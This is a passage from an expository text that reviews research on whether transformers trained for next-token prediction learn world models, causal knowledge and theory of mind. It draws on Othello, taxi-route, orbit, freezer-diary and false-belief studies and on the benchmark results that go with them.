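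Two later analyses show that the internal board is less complete than this suggests. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) retested the two original Othello models, one trained on computer-generated games and the other on tournament games. They checked whether each model accepted the same continuations after different openings that led to the same board. The first model did well, but the tournament model failed for most pairs of openings, although the two had scored about equally on earlier tests. When the researchers forced unusual moves, the tournament model immediately began making illegal ones. Good players avoid most legal moves, so tournament games contain far fewer kinds of position to learn from.

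In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took models trained to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The boards often contained errors, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. The models had recovered enough of the board to choose a move, but not always the whole position.

This can be consistent with the result about optimal prediction, even though two boards with the same legal moves now will usually have different ones later. A transformer can go back to the list of moves at every turn, so it needs only enough of the board to predict the current move and can compute the other squares when they matter.

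### A taxi that loses its place

In the main experiment of their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the transformers had to predict the next turn. The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly 100% of the turns the models rated most likely were legal, and a probe could find the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

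Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination can continue with the same turns. On a test of whether a model accepts the same continuations for both routes, a model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have needed flyovers across other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they inserted errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

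The weaknesses mattered when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, 66% of its routes were valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 6% were. Half of the random-walk model's routes were still valid when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

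Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that always allows exactly the legal next tokens must have recovered the whole structure of the map. Being almost always right guarantees much less. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a predictor that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one in seven predicts a legal move in over 99% of positions. If the players choose at random, its loss is also close to the lowest possible.

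But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the taxi model trained on random walks had a good map. They could use the model's activity to identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections, and to predict which intersection came next for 89% of the streets they tested. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its activity so that the taxi seemed to be at a different intersection next to its destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of cases. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

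The model produced the strange routes because it misrepresented the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so the representations overlap. When a taxi had already driven a long way and was still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its true position became weak. The representation of another intersection could then dominate and cause an illegal turn. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of routes with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

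Many of these errors did no harm, because the model represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. If it confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can often use its record of recent positions to correct the error.

A model's internal map may be accurate even if the map drawn from its output is bad. Similarly, a language model could correctly record that the butler is dead and still give him dialogue, because after six long chapters the record has too little influence on the next word. It would also be a mistake to judge a model only by its internal map, since decoding the map alone would not have let researchers predict when the taxi would get lost.

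Training data made the largest difference. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in a model trained on shortest routes, although nearly all its suggested turns were legal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task. Zhong and colleagues compared models' internal activity on routes that led to the same next position and had the same goal. In an ordinary next-token model, the cosine similarity was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is the maximum. Training the model to predict four tokens ahead raised this to between 0.32 and 0.44.

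### Orbits without gravity

A model may also predict well using a description of the world other than the one researchers look for. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

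The forces the model predicted followed no sensible law. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one. One formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. As a control, the researchers gave a simpler predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law.

The test was demanding in one respect, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but the planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly does. Learning the planets' masses would therefore have done little to improve the predictions of a model trained only on paths, whereas the control received the masses directly. This doesn't explain why most of the fitted formulas also left out distance.

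In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model split positions into tokens. It had 7,000 separate tokens for each coordinate. Nothing indicated that neighboring numbers were close together, and the model had learned their order only roughly. The new study gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

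The result then depended on how many past positions the transformer could use. When it could use only the last two, a probe could read the gravitational force from its activity almost perfectly. Two positions are enough to estimate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all Newton's laws require. When the transformer could use 100 positions, the probe read the force less accurately but could recover the length and width of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. This transformer was fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it, similar to how Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by gravity.

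The ellipse method also predicted better, because averaging over many positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Minimizing loss therefore favored the description without forces. In these simulations the planets don't affect each other, so each one stays on its ellipse and both methods give the same future positions. The predictions would differ if a passing star pulled a planet off course, but the training data contained no examples of this.

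## Learning causes from text

The transformer predicted orbits by continuing an ellipse, without having to learn what keeps a planet in its orbit. Similarly, there is more than one way a language model could correctly predict that the ice cream will freeze in the freezer example from *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

A language model could learn that "frozen" often follows "freezer". It could learn the causal statements that people make, such as "ice cream melts if you leave it out". Or it could learn enough about heat to predict the result of an action that no text describes. Suppose someone unplugs a freezer full of ice cream in an unheated Antarctic hut in winter. Word association favors melting, because unplugged freezers and melted ice cream appear together in stories. But a model that has learned why unplugging a freezer normally melts the ice cream should predict that it stays frozen.

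### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Suppose a diary records each day whether a freezer's fan was running and whether the ice cream was firm.

- **Association:** How often is the ice cream firm on days when the fan is running? This is P(firm | fan on), and the diary contains the answer.
- **Intervention:** How often would the ice cream be firm if someone switched the fan on by hand? This is P(firm | do(fan on)), where "do" means that someone forces the fan on instead of just observing it.
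- **Counterfactual:** Yesterday the fan was off and the ice cream was soft. Would it have been firm if the fan had been running?

Elias Bareinboim, Pearl and others have shown that data on one level generally do not settle questions on the next. Richens and Everitt (2024) write in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that knowing every observed frequency is almost never enough to work out the effects of every intervention.

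Experiments don't settle every counterfactual either. Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. A patient who took the drug and stayed ill would have recovered without it in the second case but not in the first, and the trial results are the same in both.

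### Two freezers with the same diary

Two freezers can produce the same diary, here over 100 days, even though their fans do different things:

| | Ice cream firm | Ice cream soft |
|---|---|---|
| Fan running | 45 days | 5 days |
| Fan off | 5 days | 45 days |

In freezer A, the fan blows cold air over the food. The owner runs the fan on half of the days, chosen at random. The ice cream is firm on 90% of the days with the fan and 10% of the days without it.

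In freezer B, the fan has no effect on the food. A faulty thermostat keeps the ice cream firm on only half the days. A sensor responds to the temperature and starts the fan on 90% of the firm days and 10% of the soft ones.

If someone now switches the fan on by hand every day, the ice cream will be firm on 90% of days in freezer A but still only 50% in freezer B.

Each sentence appears equally often in both diaries. After "The fan was running and the ice cream was", the best prediction gives "firm" a probability of 90%, so the lowest possible average loss on that word is 0.47 bits for both freezers. However long a model trains on one of the diaries, it can't find out which freezer the diary describes.

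This problem is more basic than rare errors hidden by a low average, because here the excess loss is already zero. The loss doesn't constrain predictions for contexts that never occur, and the diary never mentions anyone switching the fan on by hand. So even a perfect predictor of this text might not have learned what the fan does.

Two things can also be correlated because a third causes both. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) discuss a real correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has per person. They give one model in which chocolate produces laureates and another in which a third factor, such as national wealth, increases both. Both models fit the data reasonably well.

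They also give a simplified version with made-up numbers. Half of all countries are rich. Among rich countries, half eat a lot of chocolate and half have many laureates, independently of each other. Poor countries do neither. So half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates. But if every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, still only a quarter of all countries would have many laureates.

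The result about levels holds in general but not in every case, because observed data sometimes contain clues to causes. *FoundCause* (2026) presents a model that predicts which of two measured quantities causes the other, using clues such as the shape of the relationship and of the random noise around it. It was right for 76.5% of pairs in a standard collection, compared with about half for random guessing. These clues help only if certain assumptions about how causes work are true, and the freezer diary, with its two yes-or-no entries, doesn't contain such clues.

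### Text that reports what people did

Real diaries, unlike this one, also record what people tried. The owner of freezer B might write, "I switched the fan on myself, but the ice cream was still soft." A model that treated freezer B like freezer A would give "firm" a probability of 90% after such an intervention, but the correct probability is 50%. Its excess loss on that word would average 0.74 bits. Training on enough of these reports would therefore push the model towards the right answer.

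Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a language model learns passively, in that it can't choose what happens in its training text, but the text isn't purely observational. Experimental results are still experimental when someone else reads about them. The web is full of scientific papers, recipes, repair guides and accounts of people debugging programs, and many of these describe an action, its result and an explanation.

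This reply defends the inference from low loss to causal knowledge only for causes that text covers. If one passage in a thousand reports someone forcing the fan on, confusing the two freezers adds just 0.0007 bits per passage to the loss, and it adds nothing if no passage reports this.

A model can still predict the result of a new action by combining causes that text does cover. Many texts explain that unplugging a freezer stops the cooling, that ice melts when its surroundings are warm enough, and that Antarctica is very cold in winter. Together, these facts are enough to answer the question about the hut, even if nobody has written about such a case. But the model must have learned them in a form it can combine, and low loss on the original texts doesn't guarantee that.

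### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues accept that text gives models a "loop hole" in the result about levels. Someone with only temperature readings from different altitudes has to infer that altitude affects temperature, but Wikipedia states it. A model can learn that statement as it learns any other pattern of words, without inferring anything from measurements.

They formalize this with what they call a meta-model, a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. In the chocolate example, one such variable is the diagram of what causes what. The diagram has no arrow from chocolate to laureates, so anyone who observes it can conclude that forcing people to eat chocolate would not change the number of laureates. In this way, someone can answer a question about an intervention by observing text.

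They conjecture that this explains all of language models' success with causal questions, and that a model answers correctly only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to lower the training loss. They call such models "causal parrots". A causal parrot could have very low loss on ordinary text and give many correct causal answers, but it would fail when nobody had written the answer down.

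Proving the conjecture would require finding the relevant facts in the training data and showing that repeating them minimizes the loss. Zečević and colleagues consider this infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only how well models answer causal questions. Twenty questions gave chains such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got them all right. On 36 questions about everyday physics, GPT-3 got 61% right and GPT-4 got 92%. GPT-4 may have trained on both sets of questions, which were already online.

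GPT-3's answers to one trick question do look like repetition. Asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, it answered that the metal is. When the prompt described that as most people's answer and continued "but in reality", GPT-3 answered that they weigh the same. The new wording added no information about metal or feathers, but people usually introduce a correction that way.

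Another of their tests counts against the strong form of the conjecture. They asked six questions about causal chains between made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-4 answered all six correctly without worked examples, while GPT-3 got none right. Because the things were made up, GPT-4 couldn't have been repeating stored causal facts about them, and must have applied a general pattern to the causes stated in the question. That is a modest ability, and GPT-4 also had training beyond next-token prediction.

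### Learning to experiment by imitation

A model that can't predict what the fan does might still be able to run an experiment to find out. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether passive training can produce this ability. They trained a small transformer-based agent on records of an expert working with systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in each system. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then chose the best action for raising a particular variable. The agent learned only to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

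In every training example, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. The researchers then let the agent act for itself in new systems where changing D was the best way to raise E. It experimented, found that D affected E, and used this to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

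In a version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had never appeared in training. In all these tasks, the agent had to be able to intervene to succeed. Further tests confirmed that only observing a new system was not enough.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a base model, on text descriptions of objects that differed in color, shape and texture. One of these features determined which object earned a reward, but Chinchilla wasn't told which feature it was. It could change an object to make it unique in one feature, see whether picking it up earned a reward, and use the results to make a final choice. In the four worked examples in its prompt, the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could solve new cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples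 included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

This is good evidence against the claim that a passively trained model can only repeat causal facts. Chinchilla had learned enough from predicting text to apply a short demonstration of how to experiment to a cause that the demonstration never involved. But the systems were small, and the smaller agent trained only on records from an expert who experimented well. Lampinen and colleagues say that passive learning isn't as good as active learning and that hidden common causes remain a serious problem.

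Having a strategy for finding causes is also different from knowing them. After training on the diary, a model with such a strategy could propose switching the fan on by hand, but it still couldn't predict what would happen.

### Does training find causes by comparing texts?

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that ordinary training already resembles the experimental method. To find out which switch controls a ceiling light, people flip one switch at a time. If the light changes, that switch makes a difference. Pietsch argues that training does something similar with words, because text contains a huge number of passages that differ in some respects and not in others.

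Pietsch's example uses sentences about translation. "The English word 'dog' translates to the German" continues with "Hund". Changing "German" to "French" makes the next word "chien", and changing "dog" to "cat" instead makes it "Katze". Changing "word" to "token" makes no difference. A model that misses any of these facts will get at least one sentence wrong and have a higher loss, so gradient descent should tend to correct it. Pietsch also points out that developers usually delete repeated sentences from training text and look for variety, as we'd expect if differences between passages matter more than repetition.

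Pietsch applies the same reasoning to causes. Rain makes a street wet, and people wearing raincoats coincide with a wet street 95% of the time. He argues that training should teach a model to ignore the raincoats, because relying on them even slightly would lead to errors that relying on rain alone avoids.

That is right if the text mentions both. But suppose a passage mentions only the raincoats. If wet and dry streets are equally common, a model that ignores the raincoats has a loss of 1 bit on whether the street is wet. A model that uses them to predict both wet and dry streets with 95% accuracy has a loss of 0.29 bits. Low loss therefore requires using the raincoats, even though handing out raincoats doesn't make a street wet.

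The same gap appears in the freezer example. Changing "running" to "off" lowers the probability of "firm" from 90% to 10% in both diaries, but the fan affects the ice cream only in freezer A.

Pietsch's method excludes freezer B because it requires everything else that might matter to stay the same between the cases, and in freezer B the temperature changes along with the fan. For language models, he takes this requirement to mean that the preceding text must determine the probabilities of the next word, and he thinks the models' success shows that it usually does. But the text before "firm" determines those probabilities equally well in both diaries, so success at predicting words can't show that the requirement is met for the things the words describe.

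His argument works best where writers happen to describe many combinations of circumstances. Stories describe freezers with and without power, in hot kitchens and cold garages, with their doors open and closed. This variety rules out many false causes, but not necessarily all of them.

### What adapting to change requires

Richens and Everitt prove that some agents must have learned what causes what. The agents they study make a decision, such as a diagnosis or a bet, that doesn't affect the situation. Someone changes the situation and tells the agent what changed. If the agent still decides well after every change in a large set, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes.

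The freezers can show how this works. Suppose an agent bets on whether the ice cream is firm and wins $1 if it is right. Someone flips a weighted coin. With probability q, they take the ice cream out and let it soften, and otherwise they switch the fan on by hand. The agent knows q but not how the coin landed. Write p for the probability that the ice cream is firm after someone forces the fan on. The agent should bet on "firm" as long as

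(1 − q) × p > ½

For freezer A, p is 0.9, so a good agent switches its bet to "soft" when q passes 0.44. For freezer B, p is 0.5, so the agent should bet on "soft" as soon as q is above zero. An observer can calculate p by varying q and watching where the bet changes, and so tell which freezer the agent expects.

Richens and Everitt generalize this idea. If an agent chooses perfectly under all such mixtures of changes, an observer can recover the full causal diagram, with its probabilities, for everything that affects the payoff, except in finely tuned cases. If the agent falls short of the best possible result by a small amount δ, the observer can recover an approximate version whose error grows in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough for choosing well after such changes.

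Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The doctor can't spend months making random decisions to see what happens. To judge the patients' risks correctly from the start, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem requires good decisions after changes to every relevant part of the situation, including changes that never occurred in training. Low loss requires only good predictions on text from the same source as the training text. A model of the freezer diary can meet this requirement perfectly and still fail the betting test, so the theorem does not directly supply the missing step in the argument from low loss.

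Richens and Everitt recognize this limit. They write that an agent trained across many situations needs to learn causes in order to adapt, but that learning them from the training data may be impossible. Web text covers many situations, from hospitals to broken freezers, so a model that predicts all of it well has probably learned a good deal about causes. The theorem doesn't establish how much, although Richens and Everitt expect that adapting to a smaller set of changes still requires some causal knowledge.

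A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result can act perfectly without learning how its actions change the world. Next-token training doesn't require a model to learn this either, because the training text is already written and the model's predictions can't change what comes next.

### Scores on causal tests

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can identify when correlations establish causes. Their paper, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems. Each problem gives the correlations among up to six variables, with no other variables involved, and proposes a causal conclusion. The model has to determine whether the conclusion must be true.

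Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If C caused them both, or if one of them affected the other through C, then A and B would normally correlate too. So A and B must both cause C, which makes "A directly causes C" a valid conclusion. The freezer diary has only two variables, so "the fan directly causes firmness" is not a valid conclusion there, because firmness could be affecting the fan instead.

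About 15% of the test conclusions are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is zero for such a model and 100 for a perfect one. GPT-4 scored 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. One model they trained on the problems scored 95, but only 55 when they reworded the conclusions, so it had relied heavily on shortcuts in the wording.

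Scores have risen a lot since then. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave newer models a standard procedure for solving these problems. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 with the whole procedure in one prompt and 84 with the procedure split into four steps. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports a score of 93 for the Chinese model GLM-5.1 with an added agent method that uses interventions. On larger problems, with 7 to 24 variables, the best models using this method scored 81 to 82.

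Newer models also do well on tests that cover all three of Pearl's levels. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested models on newly generated questions from the CLadder benchmark, in which the model must draw a conclusion from a causal structure and some probabilities described in words. GPT-5.2 answered 91.7% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 94.7%. On GPT-5.2's weakest type of question, its score was 58.6% and GPT-5.5's was 94.5%. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests AI agents on causal problems in data analysis, GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% of the time in one set of results and GPT-6 passed 96.1%.

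High scores can mislead if the questions are easier than they look. In freezer A, the ice cream is firm 90% of the time whether someone observes the fan running or switches it on. A model that confuses observing the fan with switching it on still gets the right answer, and only a case like freezer B exposes the mistake. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) found that, before filtering, a calculation from a lower level could correctly answer 57.9% of its automatically generated questions about interventions and counterfactuals. On the test built with filtering, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, averaged 46.1%.

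Even a perfect score on Corr2Cause or CLadder would not show what a model has learned about causes from its training text, because both tests supply the facts in the prompt and measure how well the model reasons about causes. The newer systems' scores reflect reinforcement learning as well as next-word prediction.

An experiment with invented machines could separate these effects. Researchers could train base models on diaries from many devices like freezers A and B, with only some of the diaries reporting what happened when someone forced the fan on. They could then ask the models what would happen if someone forced the fan on in the other devices. If a new device's diary contained only the table of firm and soft days, a model could only guess based on how common each type of device was. But if the diary also mentioned a temperature sensor wired to the fan, a model that had learned how such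 devices work should lower its estimate from 90% towards 50%.

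## Predicting what people believe and intend

To predict what people in a text will do and say, a model needs to know what they believe, even when those beliefs are false. For example, someone who doesn't know the freezer is empty will still go to it for ice cream. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind". *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists it among the things a model must have to remove its last errors.

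### The box or the basket

In one story from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Sean puts his book in a box and takes a sweater from a basket. Anna comes in, and Sean goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to the basket. Sean comes back to read some more, and the last sentence begins "Sean goes to get the book from the".

The next word should be "box", because Sean left the book there and didn't see Anna move it to the basket. A model that tracks only where the book is will predict "basket". In a second version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves, so "basket" is right. A model that tracks Sean's belief will also predict "basket" there, so only the first version distinguishes the two models.

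People in stories usually know where their things are, so a model can usually predict where they will look by tracking only the object. Suppose characters always look where they believe an object is, and are mistaken in one scene out of twenty. A model that doesn't track beliefs does best by giving the true location a probability of 95%, for an average loss of 0.29 bits on the words naming where the character looks. A model that tracks beliefs perfectly has no loss on those words.

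A shortcut could remove much of that loss. Phrases like "while he is away" often come before a mistake, so a model could learn to predict the old location whenever it sees such a phrase. The shortcut fails if Anna phones Sean in the kitchen to tell him about the move.

Readers also infer beliefs from actions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Sean saw the move through the kitchen door. If he did, he goes to the basket 90% of the time. If he didn't, he goes there 10% of the time, perhaps for another sweater. Once he walks to the basket, the two explanations are equally likely (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so the probability that he knows rises from 10% to 50%. Anna might now ask how he knew. Her words also depend on her intentions, since she may have been hiding the book.

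### How much belief tracking comes from text

Trott and colleagues wanted to know how much of people's ability to track beliefs could come from language alone. They wrote 12 scenarios like Sean's, with 16 versions of each. Every passage mentioned each location twice, and the researchers varied which one came first and which came last, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the most frequent or most recent location. Half the passages ended with an action, such as going to get the book, and half with a phrase like "Sean thinks the book is in the".

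The researchers tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. It gave the right location a higher probability than the wrong one in 74.5% of passages, compared with 50% for guessing. People who completed the same sentences were right 82.7% of the time. GPT-3's probabilities did not fully account for how people's answers depended on whether the character had seen the move. The researchers concluded that exposure to language could explain part of the human ability, but people must also rely on something else, such as an innate capacity or experience beyond language.

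The human score depends on which participants the researchers counted. They recruited 1,156 people online, and 513 of them failed a question about where the object had been. Accuracy was 55.8% with everyone included. Excluding only answers that named neither location raised it to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. The researchers had set the exclusion rules in advance, and many of the wrong answers looked careless, so 82.7% is probably the better estimate for attentive readers.

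The comparison also shows only what GPT-3 had learned from text, and a better model might learn more from the same text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on 41 open models. Only 14 made reliably different predictions depending on whether the character had seen the move, and none fully accounted for people's answers. Larger models did better, gaining about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models.

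Base models matter most for the argument about prediction. In the original study, the base version of GPT-3 produced the right word for only 60.4% of passages, compared with 73.4% for the version trained on instructions, which suggested that much of the ability came from later training. But in the new study, the base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the best performers, with a top score of 74.5%, and training on instructions made no significant difference across the 41 models. Next-token prediction can therefore produce some belief tracking without later training.

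In the new study, both people and models were also more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false, so a model can learn this shortcut from the word alone, without following who saw what. People seem to use the shortcut too. The effect of the wording was about as strong in people as in the average model, but whether John saw the book being moved had a much larger effect on people than on any model.

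### Popcorn in a bag marked "chocolate"

The best-known dispute over these tests began when Kosinski (2023) reported, in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, that GPT-3 models had gone from solving 40% of false-belief tasks to 70% in under two years. The next version, GPT-3.5, solved about 90%. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket.

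Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made four small changes to each of these stories. Each change should have removed the false belief, or at least the reason for it, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the old answer:

| Change to the story | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
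| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a program gets 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply, no matter how many easy products it gets right. GPT-3.5's answers fit two simple rules: people believe the labels they read, and they look for an object where it no longer is.

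Small differences in how a story was typed could also change GPT-3.5's answer. When the bag was transparent and the prompt said that Sam loves eating what she has found, the model favored popcorn, at 58%. It had earlier favored chocolate because of an accidental extra space between two sentences.

In the revised paper *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski objected that eight examples based on two tasks don't show how often a model fails, but also adopted much stricter tests. Each task now included three stories in which the character's belief was true, for example because someone had told Sam about the popcorn. Each of the four stories also had a reversed version, with chocolate in a bag marked "popcorn". A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to solve one task. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 20%, and GPT-4's fell from 95% to 75%. Kosinski compared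 GPT-4's new score to the performance of six-year-olds. When a cousin told Sam what was in the bag, GPT-4's completions had Sam describe it as popcorn 99.6% of the time.

The strict scoring exaggerates the difference between the two models. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of the questions right would solve 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19), and one that got 98% right would solve 72%. Real errors are not independent, but a modest improvement in accuracy could account for much of the jump from 20% to 75%.

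Kosinski also suggested that GPT-3.5 might have failed with transparent containers because it didn't understand transparency, not because it couldn't reason about beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) supports this with evidence that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. The distinction matters for judging whether a model has a theory of mind, but it matters less for the loss, because a wrong prediction about Sam has the same penalty whichever piece of knowledge the model lacks.

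Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that people also do worse on altered stories, though not nearly as badly as the models. They add that readers expect writers to mention things for a reason. If a writer describes a transparent bag and then has Sam read the label, the label presumably matters, and "chocolate" is a more reasonable guess. This may excuse some of GPT-3.5's errors, but it is a weak excuse for predicting chocolate when the writer has just stated that Sam believes her friend about the popcorn.

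Later models get the simple stories mostly right. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what you know affect your judgment of what someone else believes. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% that a character would look where she believed the object was, even when it had been given the true location. The older GPT-4o's averages varied from 43% to about 77%, depending on the version of the story.

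### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) investigated how models get such answers right. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob or Carla believes a container holds. If Bob didn't see Carla fill the cup, the right answer for what he believes it holds is "unknown".

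The researchers mainly studied a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They found that it uses a method they call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom ticket. One half of the ticket stays with the coat, and the guest keeps the other half until it is time to collect it. The model does this in two steps:

1. As it processes the story, it labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla (second character), the cup (second object) and coffee (second drink). When a question mentions Carla and the cup, their labels match the stored ones and retrieve "second drink".
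2. The label "second drink" then matches the one stored with "coffee", and the model retrieves the word itself.

To test this, the researchers used another story in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They took the model's activity at the last position before its answer and put it into the same position when the model read the original story. When they did this in the late layers, the model answered "tea", so by then its activity contained the word. When they did it in the middle layers, the model answered "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories but is the first drink in the original one. The activity there must therefore have contained the label "first drink" instead of any particular word.

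The model uses a similar method to track what characters can see. If the text says that Bob can observe Carla, the model should answer "coffee" when asked what Bob believes is in her cup. The researchers took activity from a story in which Bob could see her and put it into one in which he couldn't. Replacing the activity at the sentence about what Bob could see changed the answer up to layer 23. Replacing it at the question changed the answer only after layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only when both were replaced. This is what we'd expect if the two positions held information that had to match, since replacing only one would leave a mismatch.

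Like the models that tracked the contents of boxes, this one combines the information it needs when it reaches a question, without first working out everything each character believes. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training favors this because a model can't know in advance which details will matter later. But they analyzed only 80 stories per experiment, all with questions the model had answered correctly, and the model had also been trained to follow instructions. The experiments explain how the model succeeds in simple cases, but they don't show how often it succeeds or whether next-token prediction alone produced the method.

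### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

The method may not be specific to minds. If a food truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, an earlier photograph still shows it on Elm Avenue, just as someone who left before the move still believes it is there. Programs contain a similar distinction. In Python, "b = a.copy()" makes b a separate copy of the list a, so b keeps the old values when a changes. But "b = a" only makes b a second name for the same list, so b changes too.

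In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model all three kinds of problem. They measured the effect of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. One group of heads signaled whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. Mostly the same heads did this in all three cases. The researchers could also change the model's answers about beliefs with a signal taken from another kind of problem. A signal from photographs had 111% of the effect of one from belief stories, and a signal from code had 75%. Belief signals worked less well on the other problems, with 68% of the usual effect on photographs and 36% on code.

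The shared mechanism helps explain how a model could learn to track false beliefs from a weak signal. Stories about mistaken people may be rare, but a model can also learn from outdated maps, old news reports and millions of programs. Learning from all of these would reduce loss more than learning from belief stories alone. The shared mechanism also makes success on a false-belief test weak evidence of a special understanding of people. In humans, by contrast, one brain region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs or maps. Sahin and colleagues didn't rule out that the model also has components specific to beliefs, and they didn't test whether the shared mechanism comes from next-token prediction or later training.

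### Stories the models may have seen before

Psychologists have used false-belief stories since the 1980s, so web text contains many of them, along with explanations of the right answers. A model could memorize the plot and change the names. GPT-3.5's answer about Mark looks like an example of this, since it predicted that he would believe the cat was somewhere other than where he had put it. But the altered story also includes the statement that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might mislead a hurried person too.

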